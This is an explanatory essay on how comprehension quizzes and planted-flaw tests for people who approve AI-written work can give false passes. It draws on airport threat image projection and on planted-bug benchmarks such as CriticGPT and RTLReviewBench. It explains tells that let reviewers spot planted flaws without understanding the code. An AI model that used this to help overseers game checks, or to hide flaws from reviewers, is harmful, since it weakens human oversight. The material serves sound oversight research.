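# How comprehension tests for overseers get gamed without real understanding

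## What it means for an overseer to pass without understanding

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces and can correct or stop it. As AI systems take on longer pieces of work, overseers often have to approve something they did not make. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs largely on its own, for a function that calculates what each member of a club owes. The agent writes the function, the automatic checks pass, and the agent reports that the change is ready. The engineer skims the report and presses "approve". A short multiple-choice quiz about the change then opens. She gets enough answers right, and the code goes live even though the function ignores refunds, so a charge that the club has refunded still counts against the member.

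The refund mistake in this scene comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, a study in which Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted it in a coding agent's work to see whether programmers would catch it. The quiz resembles *PR Quiz*, dkamm's add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub. When a reviewer approves a change of 100 lines or more, an OpenAI model writes questions about it. By default, the reviewer has ten minutes and three attempts, and the tool can block the release of code the reviewer does not understand.

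The engineer is the overseer, the person or team who must approve or reject what an AI system has produced. The verdict is the conclusion she receives and the reasons for it, in this case "this code is safe to release". The coding agent is the assistant, which can be any AI system that prepares the verdict or helps the overseer judge it. The quiz is a comprehension test, which is any procedure whose result people take as evidence that the overseer understands the verdict. Her result was a false pass, a pass by someone who does not understand the verdict.

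### What the overseer has to be able to do

Knowing that a verdict is true takes less than understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who knows that it is raining just by opening her eyes, but has no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding includes grasping how facts are connected. The entry cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom understanding a thing means placing it in a "network of possibility", which includes how it would relate to things that have not happened. An engineer who has watched the billing function return the right total for the supplied example knows one fact about it. If she understands the function, she can also work out the total for a member who was refunded in full.

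As a working standard, an overseer understands a verdict when she can tell whether it is sound, and could still tell if the facts changed. This is fairly modest, since she doesn't need to be able to write the code herself. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which collects software practitioners' accounts of losing their grip on their own systems, likewise advises preserving the knowledge that future maintenance needs, without trying to understand every generated line. But she must be able to recognise an unsound verdict. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make this point when they define human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, saying that an overseer can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise when action is needed.

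Asking overseers whether they understand does not show whether they do. According to the encyclopedia entry, Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the experiment behind the refund mistake supports him. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Of the 71 such cases with a usable result, the programmers fixed 28. They missed the defect in the other 43, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

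In 65 of the 71 cases, these programmers did more than run the compulsory checks, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would show nothing wrong, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Programmers produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they looked at it and failed to see what it meant. The overall catch rate depends heavily on which defects the experimenters chose (75% for the billing task, 8% for another), and at least one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. These limitations don't explain as easily why people who missed a defect were nearly as confident as those who found it.

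### Four formats and the shortcut each invites

If self-report is not enough, understanding has to be tested. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) lists signs that a programmer does not understand AI-assisted code, including being unable to explain how data flows through it, predicting its behaviour poorly and having little success finding defects. Each of these three signs has a test format built around it, and direct questioning is a fourth format.

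The most direct way to learn whether an overseer would notice a mistake is to insert one. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, did this with 35 students, academics and professional developers, who wrote one small program unaided and another with the help of an AI chatbot. The experimenters then edited the programs by hand, for instance adding one to a number, negating a condition or changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find the edits. On average, participants found 11% more of these planted flaws in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated, and finished 20% faster. The test is easy to mark and works on any program. But an overseer can game it by looking for tells, features that mark a flaw as planted and have nothing to do with why it is a flaw. Someone who knows that the examiner uses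 a short list of edits can scan for a stray "+1" without knowing what the program is for.

In an explain-back test, the examinee restates the verdict and its reasons in their own words. The risk is that they have only memorised a paraphrase. Our engineer could fluently explain, in her own words, that the function adds up approved charges, subtracts refunds and skips anything cancelled. That is what the club asked for, but it is not what the code does. An examiner who had read only the agent's report would probably pass her, because her explanation matches it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* reports a similar worry from a practitioner, that reading a plausible AI-written explanation does not necessarily give a person lasting understanding.

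A prediction test has the examinee forecast what the AI system, or the program it wrote, will answer on new inputs. It measures what researchers call simulatability. The test comes close to the working standard above, since new inputs are changed facts, but a forecaster can do well by rule of thumb. An engineer who has never opened the billing function can predict what any sensible billing function would return, and she will be right on every input without a refund. She will be wrong only where the code departs from good sense, which is where the overseer was supposed to be useful. The test's value therefore depends heavily on how the examiner picks the inputs.

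Questioning, written or oral, is the most familiar format, and it can detect real differences. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with AI help and then answered questions about their own code. Those who had used a coding agent scored well below those who had used a chatbot. The obvious way to game written questions is to get the answers from somewhere else. Dkamm's quiz has settings for the time limit, the number of attempts and the files to leave out, but none that controls whether the reviewer asks another AI system for the answer. The wording of a question can also give the answer away. In *Effects of Violating Item Construction Principles*, McMorris, Brown and colleagues (1972) wrote a social studies test in which half the items contained a fault, such as a verbal cue, a grammatical mismatch or an answer whose length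 gave it away, and found that the faults made the items easier. Oral questioning, as in an examination of researchers on their own papers or a comprehension audit of overseers, makes it harder to look up answers, but people can still rehearse for the questions that examiners usually ask.

### What a score can mean

These shortcuts damage what psychologists who design tests call construct validity. A test has construct validity when its scores mean what people take them to mean. The "construct" is the quality behind the score, in this case understanding of the verdict. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores rather than to the test itself, because scores depend on who is answering and in what setting as well as on the questions. A quiz may therefore be a decent measure among engineers who haven't seen it before and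 useless in a team that has shared the answers.

Messick named two ways a test can fail to be valid. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct. For example, the edits that Oertel and colleagues used all alter something already on the page, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the same person would notice a missing rule such as the refund. A test can also measure something other than the construct. Messick called this construct-irrelevant difficulty when it lowers scores, as heavy reading demands do in a test of subject knowledge. Construct-irrelevant easiness arises when stray clues let people answer correctly for the wrong reasons, or when the material is already familiar, as when a musician has practiced the piece set for sight-reading. Every shortcut above is an example of construct-irrelevant easiness, which produces "invalidly high" scores.

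Preparing for a test can be legitimate. The US National Academies point out that getting students used to a test's format can make their scores more valid, if anxiety had been holding them down. Coaching here means preparation that raises the score more than the understanding the test is meant to measure. It is hard to tell coaching from legitimate preparation because people who expect a test behave differently, sometimes for the better. Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their study from participants during the programming phase so that nobody would study the code unusually hard. They drew on earlier experiments on people who hand mental work to a tool, in which the usual loss of memory almost vanished if participants knew that a memory test was coming. A company that requires a quiz for every approval cannot hide that the quiz is coming, and its engineers may respond by reading the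 code more closely or by learning what the quiz tends to ask.

One way to check whether a test is easy for the wrong reasons is to give it to people who never saw the material it covers. Their score is the no-material baseline. Blind guessing on four-option questions yields 25%, but general knowledge and clumsy wording can push the baseline far above that. On a quiz of ten such questions with a pass mark of seven, a blind guesser passes less than 0.4% of the time. Someone who can get 55% of the answers right without opening the change passes about 27% of the time, and about 60% of the time if the quiz allows three attempts with fresh questions. Oertel and colleagues included a similar baseline in their experiment. Each participant also looked for flaws in a third program, which they had neither written nor generated and knew only from a description of the task. They could find those flaws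 only by reading the program on the spot, so only the amount by which their score on another program exceeded their score on this one can reflect understanding they already had.

False passes make a pass weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose that 60 of 100 overseers understand the verdicts they approve, and that the test passes 90% of those who understand and 30% of those who don't. Then 66 overseers pass, of whom 54, or 82%, understand. If overseers learn how to beat the test and 80% of those who don't understand now pass, the pass rate rises from 66% to 86%, but the share of passing overseers who understand falls to 63%.

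| Out of 100 overseers | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Understand, and pass | 54 | 54 |
| Do not understand, but pass | 12 | 32 |
| Pass rate | 66% | 86% |
| Share of passes that mean understanding | 82% | 63% |

The pass rate has risen by 20 points, although nobody understands more than before. In general, if *u* is the share of overseers who understand, *s* their pass rate and *f* the pass rate of everyone else, the share of passers who understand is *us* / (*us* + (1 − *u*)*f*). When *f* equals *s*, this share equals *u*, and the test gives no information about who understands. The gamed test is close to that point, because an employer who picked an overseer at random would have a 60% chance of getting one who understands, and requiring a pass raises that chance by only three points.

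The employer also can't detect the problem from the pass rate. An honest training programme that raised the share of overseers who understand from 60% to 93%, with the test left ungamed, would produce the same 86% pass rate, but 98% of those who passed would understand. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to measure *f* directly by testing people known not to understand. The no-material baseline is the easiest way to estimate *f*, but it is probably an underestimate because a real overseer has at least seen the assistant's summary.

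### The demand for capable overseers

Part of the demand for comprehension tests comes from developers accepting code they don't understand, which a quiz at the moment of approval is meant to prevent. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described accepting working code before they could explain or safely modify it, and some handed the resulting bugs back to the AI system because nobody on the team could follow the code.

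Under the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, but probably not a club's billing function. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Neither article requires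 a comprehension test, but an organisation that has to show its overseers are competent needs some kind of evidence, and a record of passes is easy to collect.

People working on compliance have not settled whether passing a comprehension test is good evidence of understanding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to assess oversight. An auditor can complete a checklist of items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, which is cheap but may certify oversight that does not work. Researchers can instead have overseers work with a system for a set period and record whether they catch its errors, but such experiments are expensive and their results may not hold in another workplace. Langer and colleagues add that there is no clear standard for when an overseer understands a system's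 limitations sufficiently, and that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A comprehension test is attractive under these conditions because it gives a measured result and costs little more than a checklist.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, criticize governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do but offering little on whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Research has not yet filled this gap. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, find that most empirical work on overseeing AI consists of controlled studies in which people verify outputs in artificial tasks and oversight is measured by proxy, and that research on how people oversee these systems at work is only beginning.

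## Airport screeners and the fake threats inserted into their X-ray images

Since the 1990s, airports have used software to insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags that security screeners examine on the job. This technique is called threat image projection. The software logs every response, so researchers can estimate how much a tell, a cue that the threat is fake, adds to a screener's score.

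### From stored picture to hit rate

The software draws on a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. At the European airport that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, each library held about 1,000 images and showed every item from four angles. The software inserts one of these images at a random spot in the scans of between 1% and 4% of bags, adjusting its colour and brightness to suit the objects it overlaps. The screener sees a single picture of a real bag that appears to contain a weapon.

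When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, a message immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the projection disappears and she has to examine the bag again. If it was not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. If she does not react to a projected threat within a set time, she gets a message that she missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

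Airports insert fake threats partly to keep screeners alert, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and partly to measure each screener's hit rate, the share of fake threats the screener catches. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass an image test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Aviation Security* (2016), describes a similar policy at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for screening at US airports. Screeners therefore have a reason to do well on the fakes, whether or not that makes them better at finding real weapons.

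The hit rate does not count false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. Hand searches would soon expose her, but pressing it only when in doubt could go unnoticed. Buser and colleagues could not check for this because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, including many rejected only for too much liquid.

### How the software gives away a fake

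The first versions were easy to beat. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2002) reported that some early systems projected images at fixed intervals, so screeners could predict when the next one would appear. Others projected weapons when the machine was empty, or weapons larger than the bag. Better technology has largely removed these clues.

The last two faults arise because the software places a weapon at random among objects that somebody else arranged. In an implausible placement, the weapon seems to pass through something solid, such as the heel of a shoe. In an artificial alignment, it lies at an angle that nothing around it shares. For example, a laptop, watch and belt might all lie square to the tray, with a bomb at 45 degrees to them. In interviews for the 2022 study, five of nine screeners said the software sometimes positioned weapons badly. Only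 one or two mentioned each of the other faults, such as odd colours or sizes, and none had noticed a noise or delay that signalled a projection.

The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport, with at least 12 people rating each image. Of these images, 17% had implausible placement, 15% had artificial alignment, and 24% had at least one of the two. 26% showed a weapon where no attacker would leave it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these three faults.

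The faults were concentrated in trays of loose items such as shoes, jackets and keys. At least one fault appeared in 65% of those images, compared with 8% of images in which the weapon was in a suitcase, backpack or other bag. Faults are harder to notice in a full bag because a flat X-ray image often doesn't show which object lies above another, and because an odd angle stands out less among jumbled objects.

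An earlier paper by the same researchers is more reassuring, but it adds little independent evidence because the two papers appear to draw on the same rating sessions. In *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2018) reported the same 15% and 17% but concluded that 80% of images looked realistic. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, since raters who found nothing wrong with an image in general could still find a specific fault when asked about it. The raters also received an hour's introduction to the faults and could press a button to put a red frame around the weapon. Their ratings therefore show that tells are visible to someone looking for them, but not that screeners use them at work.

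### How much a tell is worth

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) also tested whether tells change what screeners catch. The researchers gave the same 600 images to 83 screeners who had not taken part in the rating study. Each image had two versions, one with the projected threat and one without. Every screener saw only one version of each image, and 150 of the 600 they judged contained a threat. They marked the position of anything suspicious and clicked "NOT OK", or clicked "OK" if they saw nothing. About 20 screeners judged each threat image, and the share who missed the threat measured its difficulty.

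Tells turn up mostly in sparse trays, where any weapon is easy to see, and in the raw data both tells went with fewer misses, so simply comparing images with and without tells would be misleading. The researchers therefore used a path model, a set of regression equations in which they specify beforehand which variables can influence which. In their model, clutter could affect how often tells appeared and how much of the weapon other objects covered, and all of these could affect the miss rate. The table gives the results in standard deviations, so 0.50 means that raising a feature by one standard deviation raises the miss rate by half a standard deviation.

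| Feature of the image | Effect on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| Weapon image that screeners often miss in any bag | +0.50 |
| Other objects covering the weapon | +0.30 |
| Clutter and opaque areas, by way of covering the weapon | +0.24 |
| Artificial alignment | −0.16 |
| Implausible placement | −0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Alignment tells made threats easier to find, but placement tells did not. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest this is because people perceive orientation before they recognise objects, so a weapon at an odd angle stands out. A screener can notice that a bomb passes through a heel only after she has distinguished the bomb from the shoe, and by then she has probably found it.

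The researchers then worked out what the airport's miss rate would be without alignment tells. On the seven-point scale for artificial alignment, images with the tell scored 2.17 points higher on average than images without it. In the model, each point on the scale lowers the miss rate by 3 percentage points, so removing the tell from an image would raise its miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six has the tell, so the airport's overall miss rate would rise by about 1.1 percentage points, from the recorded 11.7% to 12.8%.

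This correction assumes that the path model has cause and effect the right way round, that every point on the scale matters equally, and that the effect is the same in live work as in a session of 60 to 90 minutes in which a quarter of the images contained a threat. It covers only a tell that raters could consciously recognise. Statistical uncertainty alone gives the 1.1 points a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.6.

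A cruder calculation that does not need the path model also gives a small effect. Suppose an alignment tell made a weapon impossible to miss. All the misses would then fall on the five-sixths of images without the tell, where the miss rate would be 14%. If the images with the tell would otherwise be about as hard as the rest, the tell lowers the overall miss rate by at most 2.3 points.

Easy bags distort the score far more than tells do. The detection rate fell by about ten points when the researchers left out low-complexity images, and a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Easy bags are a different fault from tells, because a weapon in a nearly empty tray really is easy to recognise. In Messick's terms, a test full of such trays is too narrow because it leaves out most of the hard cases.

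### Real objects carried through the checkpoint

In a covert test, someone tries to get a prohibited item or a mock weapon past the checkpoint, and no software is involved. Buser and colleagues compared covert tests with projected threats at one airport over four years, using nearly 1.2 million projections and 1,184 covert tests with the item in a bag. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. They caught a larger share of the projected threats, so the projection score overstates how many real items they would find.

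The score still gave some indication of who was good at the job, since screeners whose projection hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Earlier evidence was weaker. Mitroff and colleagues, whose work Buser and colleagues discuss, had found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

The projection hit rate at this airport also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or more familiar with the library of fake threats, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. The data were not enough to tell which. As scores bunched near the top, it took more projections to tell screeners apart. For 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners, each screener needed 93 projections in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

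In the United States, official findings from covert tests are mostly bad and rarely include figures. Roth (2015), as inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), testified in *TSA: Security Gaps* that results at eight airports were "disappointing and troubling". His office tested 20 more airports in 2017 (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2019). Its unclassified summary (2017) lists weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures but omits the detection rates, which remain secret. The often-repeated failure rate of around 80% comes from an unnamed source who spoke to ABC News (Fortune, 2017). DHS has since become more secretive, restricting a key finding from the latest tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, according to CBS News's *A security warning, buried* (March 2026).

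That 80% can't be fairly compared with the 11.7% of projected threats that screeners missed in Europe, partly because the source is anonymous, but also because the tests measured different things. Projection tests whether a person can see a weapon in an image. The US covert tests covered the whole checkpoint, including the machines and the procedures, so a checkpoint could fail even if its screener had perfect eyesight. Covert testers can also choose where to hide a weapon, while the projection software places weapons at random.

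The difficulty of a covert test depends on the rules that testers follow. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General compared two kinds of test that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran before the attacks of September 2001. In one, regional inspectors had to put a simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag and turn it so that it was easy to see. The FAA could fine airlines only on the basis of standardised tests whose criteria the screening companies knew. In the other, an undercover unit called the Red Team hid its devices in clutter. The Red Team reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and at Frankfurt in 1996, screeners and airlines failed all of its tests.

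### When the tester is the tell

Staff can learn to recognise a covert tester, even though the test has no badly aligned image to give it away. At San Francisco between August 2003 and May 2004, control-room staff followed covert testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, and sent their descriptions to the checkpoints before the testers arrived. This stopped after an employee refused to take part, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006). In Jackson, Mississippi, in February 2004, TSA employees told screeners the testers' sex and race, the types of weapon and where they were in the bags, according to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing*. A screener with that information could pass without being able to read an X-ray image.

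Warnings can also spread without a deliberate plan to cheat. In April 2006, a TSA office sent 388 staff an email titled "Notice of Possible Security Test", which described a tester and the methods in use. A senior official recalled it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) concluded that the email had compromised upcoming tests at 11 airports. The TSA disagreed, saying there was no evidence of this and that airport police had spread the word first. Those tests mainly concerned access to secure areas, not how well screeners read X-ray images.

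None of these investigations measured how much a warning raises pass rates. The closest thing to a measurement comes from 2015, when the TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers, and the GAO reported that the earlier pass rates were probably too high. Officials at seven of ten airports said they struggled to find testers whom screeners would not recognise. But a vague warning may not help much. When the Red Team began telling FAA managers that it would be testing explosive-detection machines, without giving the exact date or time, failure rates went up slightly.

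### Making the fakes more realistic

Riz à Porta and colleagues think airports should keep using projection, since most images look realistic and the measured effect of the tells is small. They recommend putting more of the weapons into moderately or highly complex bags, where 6% of images have a tell, compared with 24% overall. The software would first have to estimate complexity, which an existing algorithm does by measuring how much of the image is dark and how much fine detail it contains. Airports should still project some weapons into trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays.

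Airports can also prepare complete images of packed bags with weapons inside and check each one for signs that it is fake before using it. This works only where screeners cannot see the actual bag. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the images that screeners catch most often once the average hit rate nears 90%, because the library has become too easy. They do not want threat image projection to replace covert tests, which can also assess hand searches and pat-downs.

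### Planted flaws in an AI-prepared verdict

When an examiner plants a flaw in an AI system's work, the surroundings were not made to fit it, just as the bags were not made to fit the threats that the projection software inserts. For example, an examiner might delete the refund rule from the club's billing function but leave behind a variable that nothing uses any more. An overseer can spot that variable, like the misaligned bomb, without understanding the code. The airport results suggest that such clues undermine a test more than inconsistencies that an overseer can notice only after working out what the code does.

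Testing overseers with planted flaws raises the same scoring problems. An examiner who counts only the planted flaws that overseers find will reward people who object to everything. The score may rank overseers fairly well and still exaggerate how many real flaws they would catch, especially if the planted ones are easy. Colleagues can also warn each other that a test is under way. The 2025 study's method would transfer, with one group rating the tells and another looking for the flaws, but the study needed 600 images and about 20 people per image. A software team that plants ten flaws a year would instead have to rely on statistical checks for tells in text and code.

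The 1.1-point figure does not apply to code review. A projected gun is a picture of a real gun, and a gun is a threat in any bag, so finding one takes much the same skill as finding a real one. But whether a line of code is a flaw depends on what the program is supposed to do. An overseer who has learned that planted flaws leave unused variables behind could use that clue to find all of them while missing every real flaw. Unlike checkpoint screeners, overseers can also search the code, compare it with an earlier version or ask another AI system to look for signs of editing.

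Instant feedback may also lead people to stop checking too soon. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see threats as projected fakes may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it added nothing. Similarly, an overseer who has found the planted flaw may feel that the job is done, although the AI system's own mistakes are still in the code. Airports make the screener examine the bag again after the fake disappears. An examiner could likewise remove the planted flaw and ask the overseer for a second verdict on the remaining code.

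## Bugs planted in code to test reviewers and their AI assistants

Software researchers plant bugs in programs because real bugs are hard to collect, and their locations and effects aren't known in advance. Whoever plants a bug knows both, so reviewers are easy to score. As with the fake weapons at airports, the meaning of the score depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble natural ones, which programmers and AI systems introduce by accident.

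Both Python functions below contain the refund mistake from the club's billing program. An examiner made the first one from a correct function by changing its last line, which used to be `return charged - refunded`.

```python
def balance(entries):
    charged = 0
    refunded = 0
    for e in entries:
        if e.kind == "charge":
            charged += e.amount
        elif e.kind == "refund":
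            refunded += e.amount
    return charged
```

```python
def balance(entries):
    total = 0
    for e in entries:
        if e.kind == "charge":
            total += e.amount
    return total
```

Both functions return the same wrong total for every member with a refund. The first contains a clue, because it adds up `refunded` but never uses it. The second has no unused variable, so a reviewer has to know the refund rule and notice that no line applies it. Programmers also leave unused variables behind by accident, so finding one doesn't prove that a bug was planted. It is a clue only if unused variables are more common with planted bugs than with natural ones.

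### Three ways to plant a bug

People can plant bugs by hand, but then the bugs reflect whatever the planter thinks of. Using a program that follows rules takes less work. It picks a random spot and swaps a variable, an operator or the order of two inputs. Researchers also use language models, sometimes combined with rules. In *BugGen 2.0* (2026), which covers computer chip designs, language models write the edits but work from a list of 16 types.

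In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs from several sources. They made the BugInstruct set by telling Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to insert bugs. For the FeatAdd set, they asked it to add a feature to a program and kept the result if the new code broke one of the program's tests. The table also gives the share of bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 could fix when given a description of the problem. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

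| Set | Origin of the bugs | Files changed | Length of change | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real bugs | 1.2 | 394 | 71% |
| R2E-Gym | Human edits, reversed | 2.6 | 353 | 64% |
| SWE-Smith | Rules and model rewrites | 1.2 | 598 | 66% |
| BugInstruct | Model told to insert a bug | 1.3 | 435 | 55% |
| FeatAdd | Model broke something by accident | 4.2 | 4,376 | 41% |

SWE-Smith has too many mistakes in logic and conditions. BugInstruct consists mostly of bookkeeping errors and code that alters data it should have copied. FeatAdd's mix of bug types is close to that of real repositories, but its changes are about ten times as long as those in the real sets because each contains a whole new feature. A reviewer could do well at telling FeatAdd bugs from real ones by length alone. The table also shows that artificial bugs aren't always easier to fix. Claude fixed the SWE-Smith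 bugs about as often as the reversed human edits, and had more trouble with the two sets it had made itself.

Other researchers have noticed that the context around a planted bug can give it away. According to *SWE-Hub* (2026), a small local edit tends to cause a failure close to the edit, and the task description often leaks the cause. To avoid this, it has one AI agent create failures that span several parts of a program and another write a report that mentions only the symptoms. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) warns that the style of the code may change suddenly where a model has inserted a security hole. It also points out that if the original code already had a bug, a reviewer who finds it gets marked down for a false alarm. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) tries to make the bugs themselves more natural by training a model on correct and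 corrupted versions of human-written programs. The resulting benchmark contains 12,629 buggy programs.

### Detectors trained on planted bugs

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) showed how misleading a score on planted bugs can be. The researchers trained a detector to spot uses of the wrong variable by showing it correct functions and copies with a randomly planted mistake. The detector was almost perfect on new functions with bugs planted the same way. When the researchers replaced the planted bugs with real ones from GitHub, its recall (the share of bugs it found) dropped by 56%. When they then added correct code to make bugs about as rare as they are in practice, its precision (the share of alarms that pointed to a real bug) fell to 3%.

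Only the drop in recall reflects the difference between planted and real bugs. The low precision has a lot to do with how rare bugs were in the researchers' main test set, which had 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. A detector trained only on planted bugs found 119 of the buggy functions, but it also wrongly flagged about 3,350 correct ones, or about one in 18.

To separate the two problems, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they gave the detector a second round of training with realistically rare bugs. The detector reached a precision of 65% and a recall of 14% when that round used real bugs, but only 36% and 6% when it used planted bugs in the same proportions. It therefore learned something from real bugs that it did not learn from planted ones, although even the better version missed most of the bugs. This does not prove that the planted bugs had tells. They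 may have been too easy, since a randomly chosen wrong variable is often one that no programmer would confuse with the right one.

### OpenAI's critics

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on errors in code. To train it, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The researchers then tested critics on inserted bugs and, separately, on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself and a human rater had noticed.

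CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

The smaller lead on natural bugs does not show that the inserted bugs had features that gave them away as planted. People found the inserted bugs harder, and the natural bugs were easy partly because someone had already caught them. The natural set also excluded mistakes that no rater had noticed, which are the ones an overseer most needs to find.

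There is better evidence that CriticGPT had adapted to the bugs it trained on. It learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and one version's critiques of natural bugs were less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was partly because CriticGPT had become more cautious and had less training overall. CriticGPT did better on both inserted and natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Planted bugs can therefore be useful for training even if they give an unreliable score.

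### Planted and natural bugs in the same designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides the most direct comparison so far between natural and planted bugs. Twelve AI models judged short pieces of chip-design code without running them. For each of 42 designs, they judged a correct version, a version with a natural bug that a language model had made while trying to write the code, and a version with one small planted edit. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions, so they were not simply more suspicious when the bugs were planted.

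Mahmud suggests that a planted edit is easier to see because it changes one visible symbol, whereas a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. Human reviewers may not find planted edits easier to see. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues that the refund mistake comes from, the defect that the fewest programmers caught was a one-character change, `<=` instead of `<`, which merged back-to-back gym classes into one. Only one of 12 programmers fixed it. Either operator looks normal to a reviewer who can't see the original code.

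AI reviewers now miss so few bugs in code of this size that the hit rate is no longer very informative. Across Mahmud's full set of 114 designs, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of bugs, but the share of correct code they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Some models also reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. Across all 12 models, reviewers named the real defect in 94% of correct detections.

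Natural bugs need checking too. Mahmud removed six supposedly buggy designs that had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. Those six had accounted for half of the bugs that the models "missed".

### Which flaws in FindTheFlaws were planted

Flaw-finding tests also exist outside code. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five sets of long answers with experts' notes on the errors, intended for research on how to oversee AI systems. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the flaws' different origins in an extended version of the paper.

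| Set | Subject | Origin of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics and science | GPT-4 inserted an error into an expert's solution |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | GPT-4 drafted a misleading solution, and experts usually revised it |
| Python650 | Programming | GPT-4 inserted a bug into a correct program |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | GPT-4 made mistakes while trying to answer |
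| CELS | Law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made mistakes while arguing for each of two opposite answers |

Only the medical set consists entirely of errors that a model made while trying to be right. CELS falls in between, since nobody inserted particular errors but half of the arguments had to defend the wrong answer. Python650 is unusually selective because the researchers kept only planted bugs that GPT-4 failed to notice. They acknowledge that introduced flaws are always somewhat artificial and that deceptive AI systems may make different errors.

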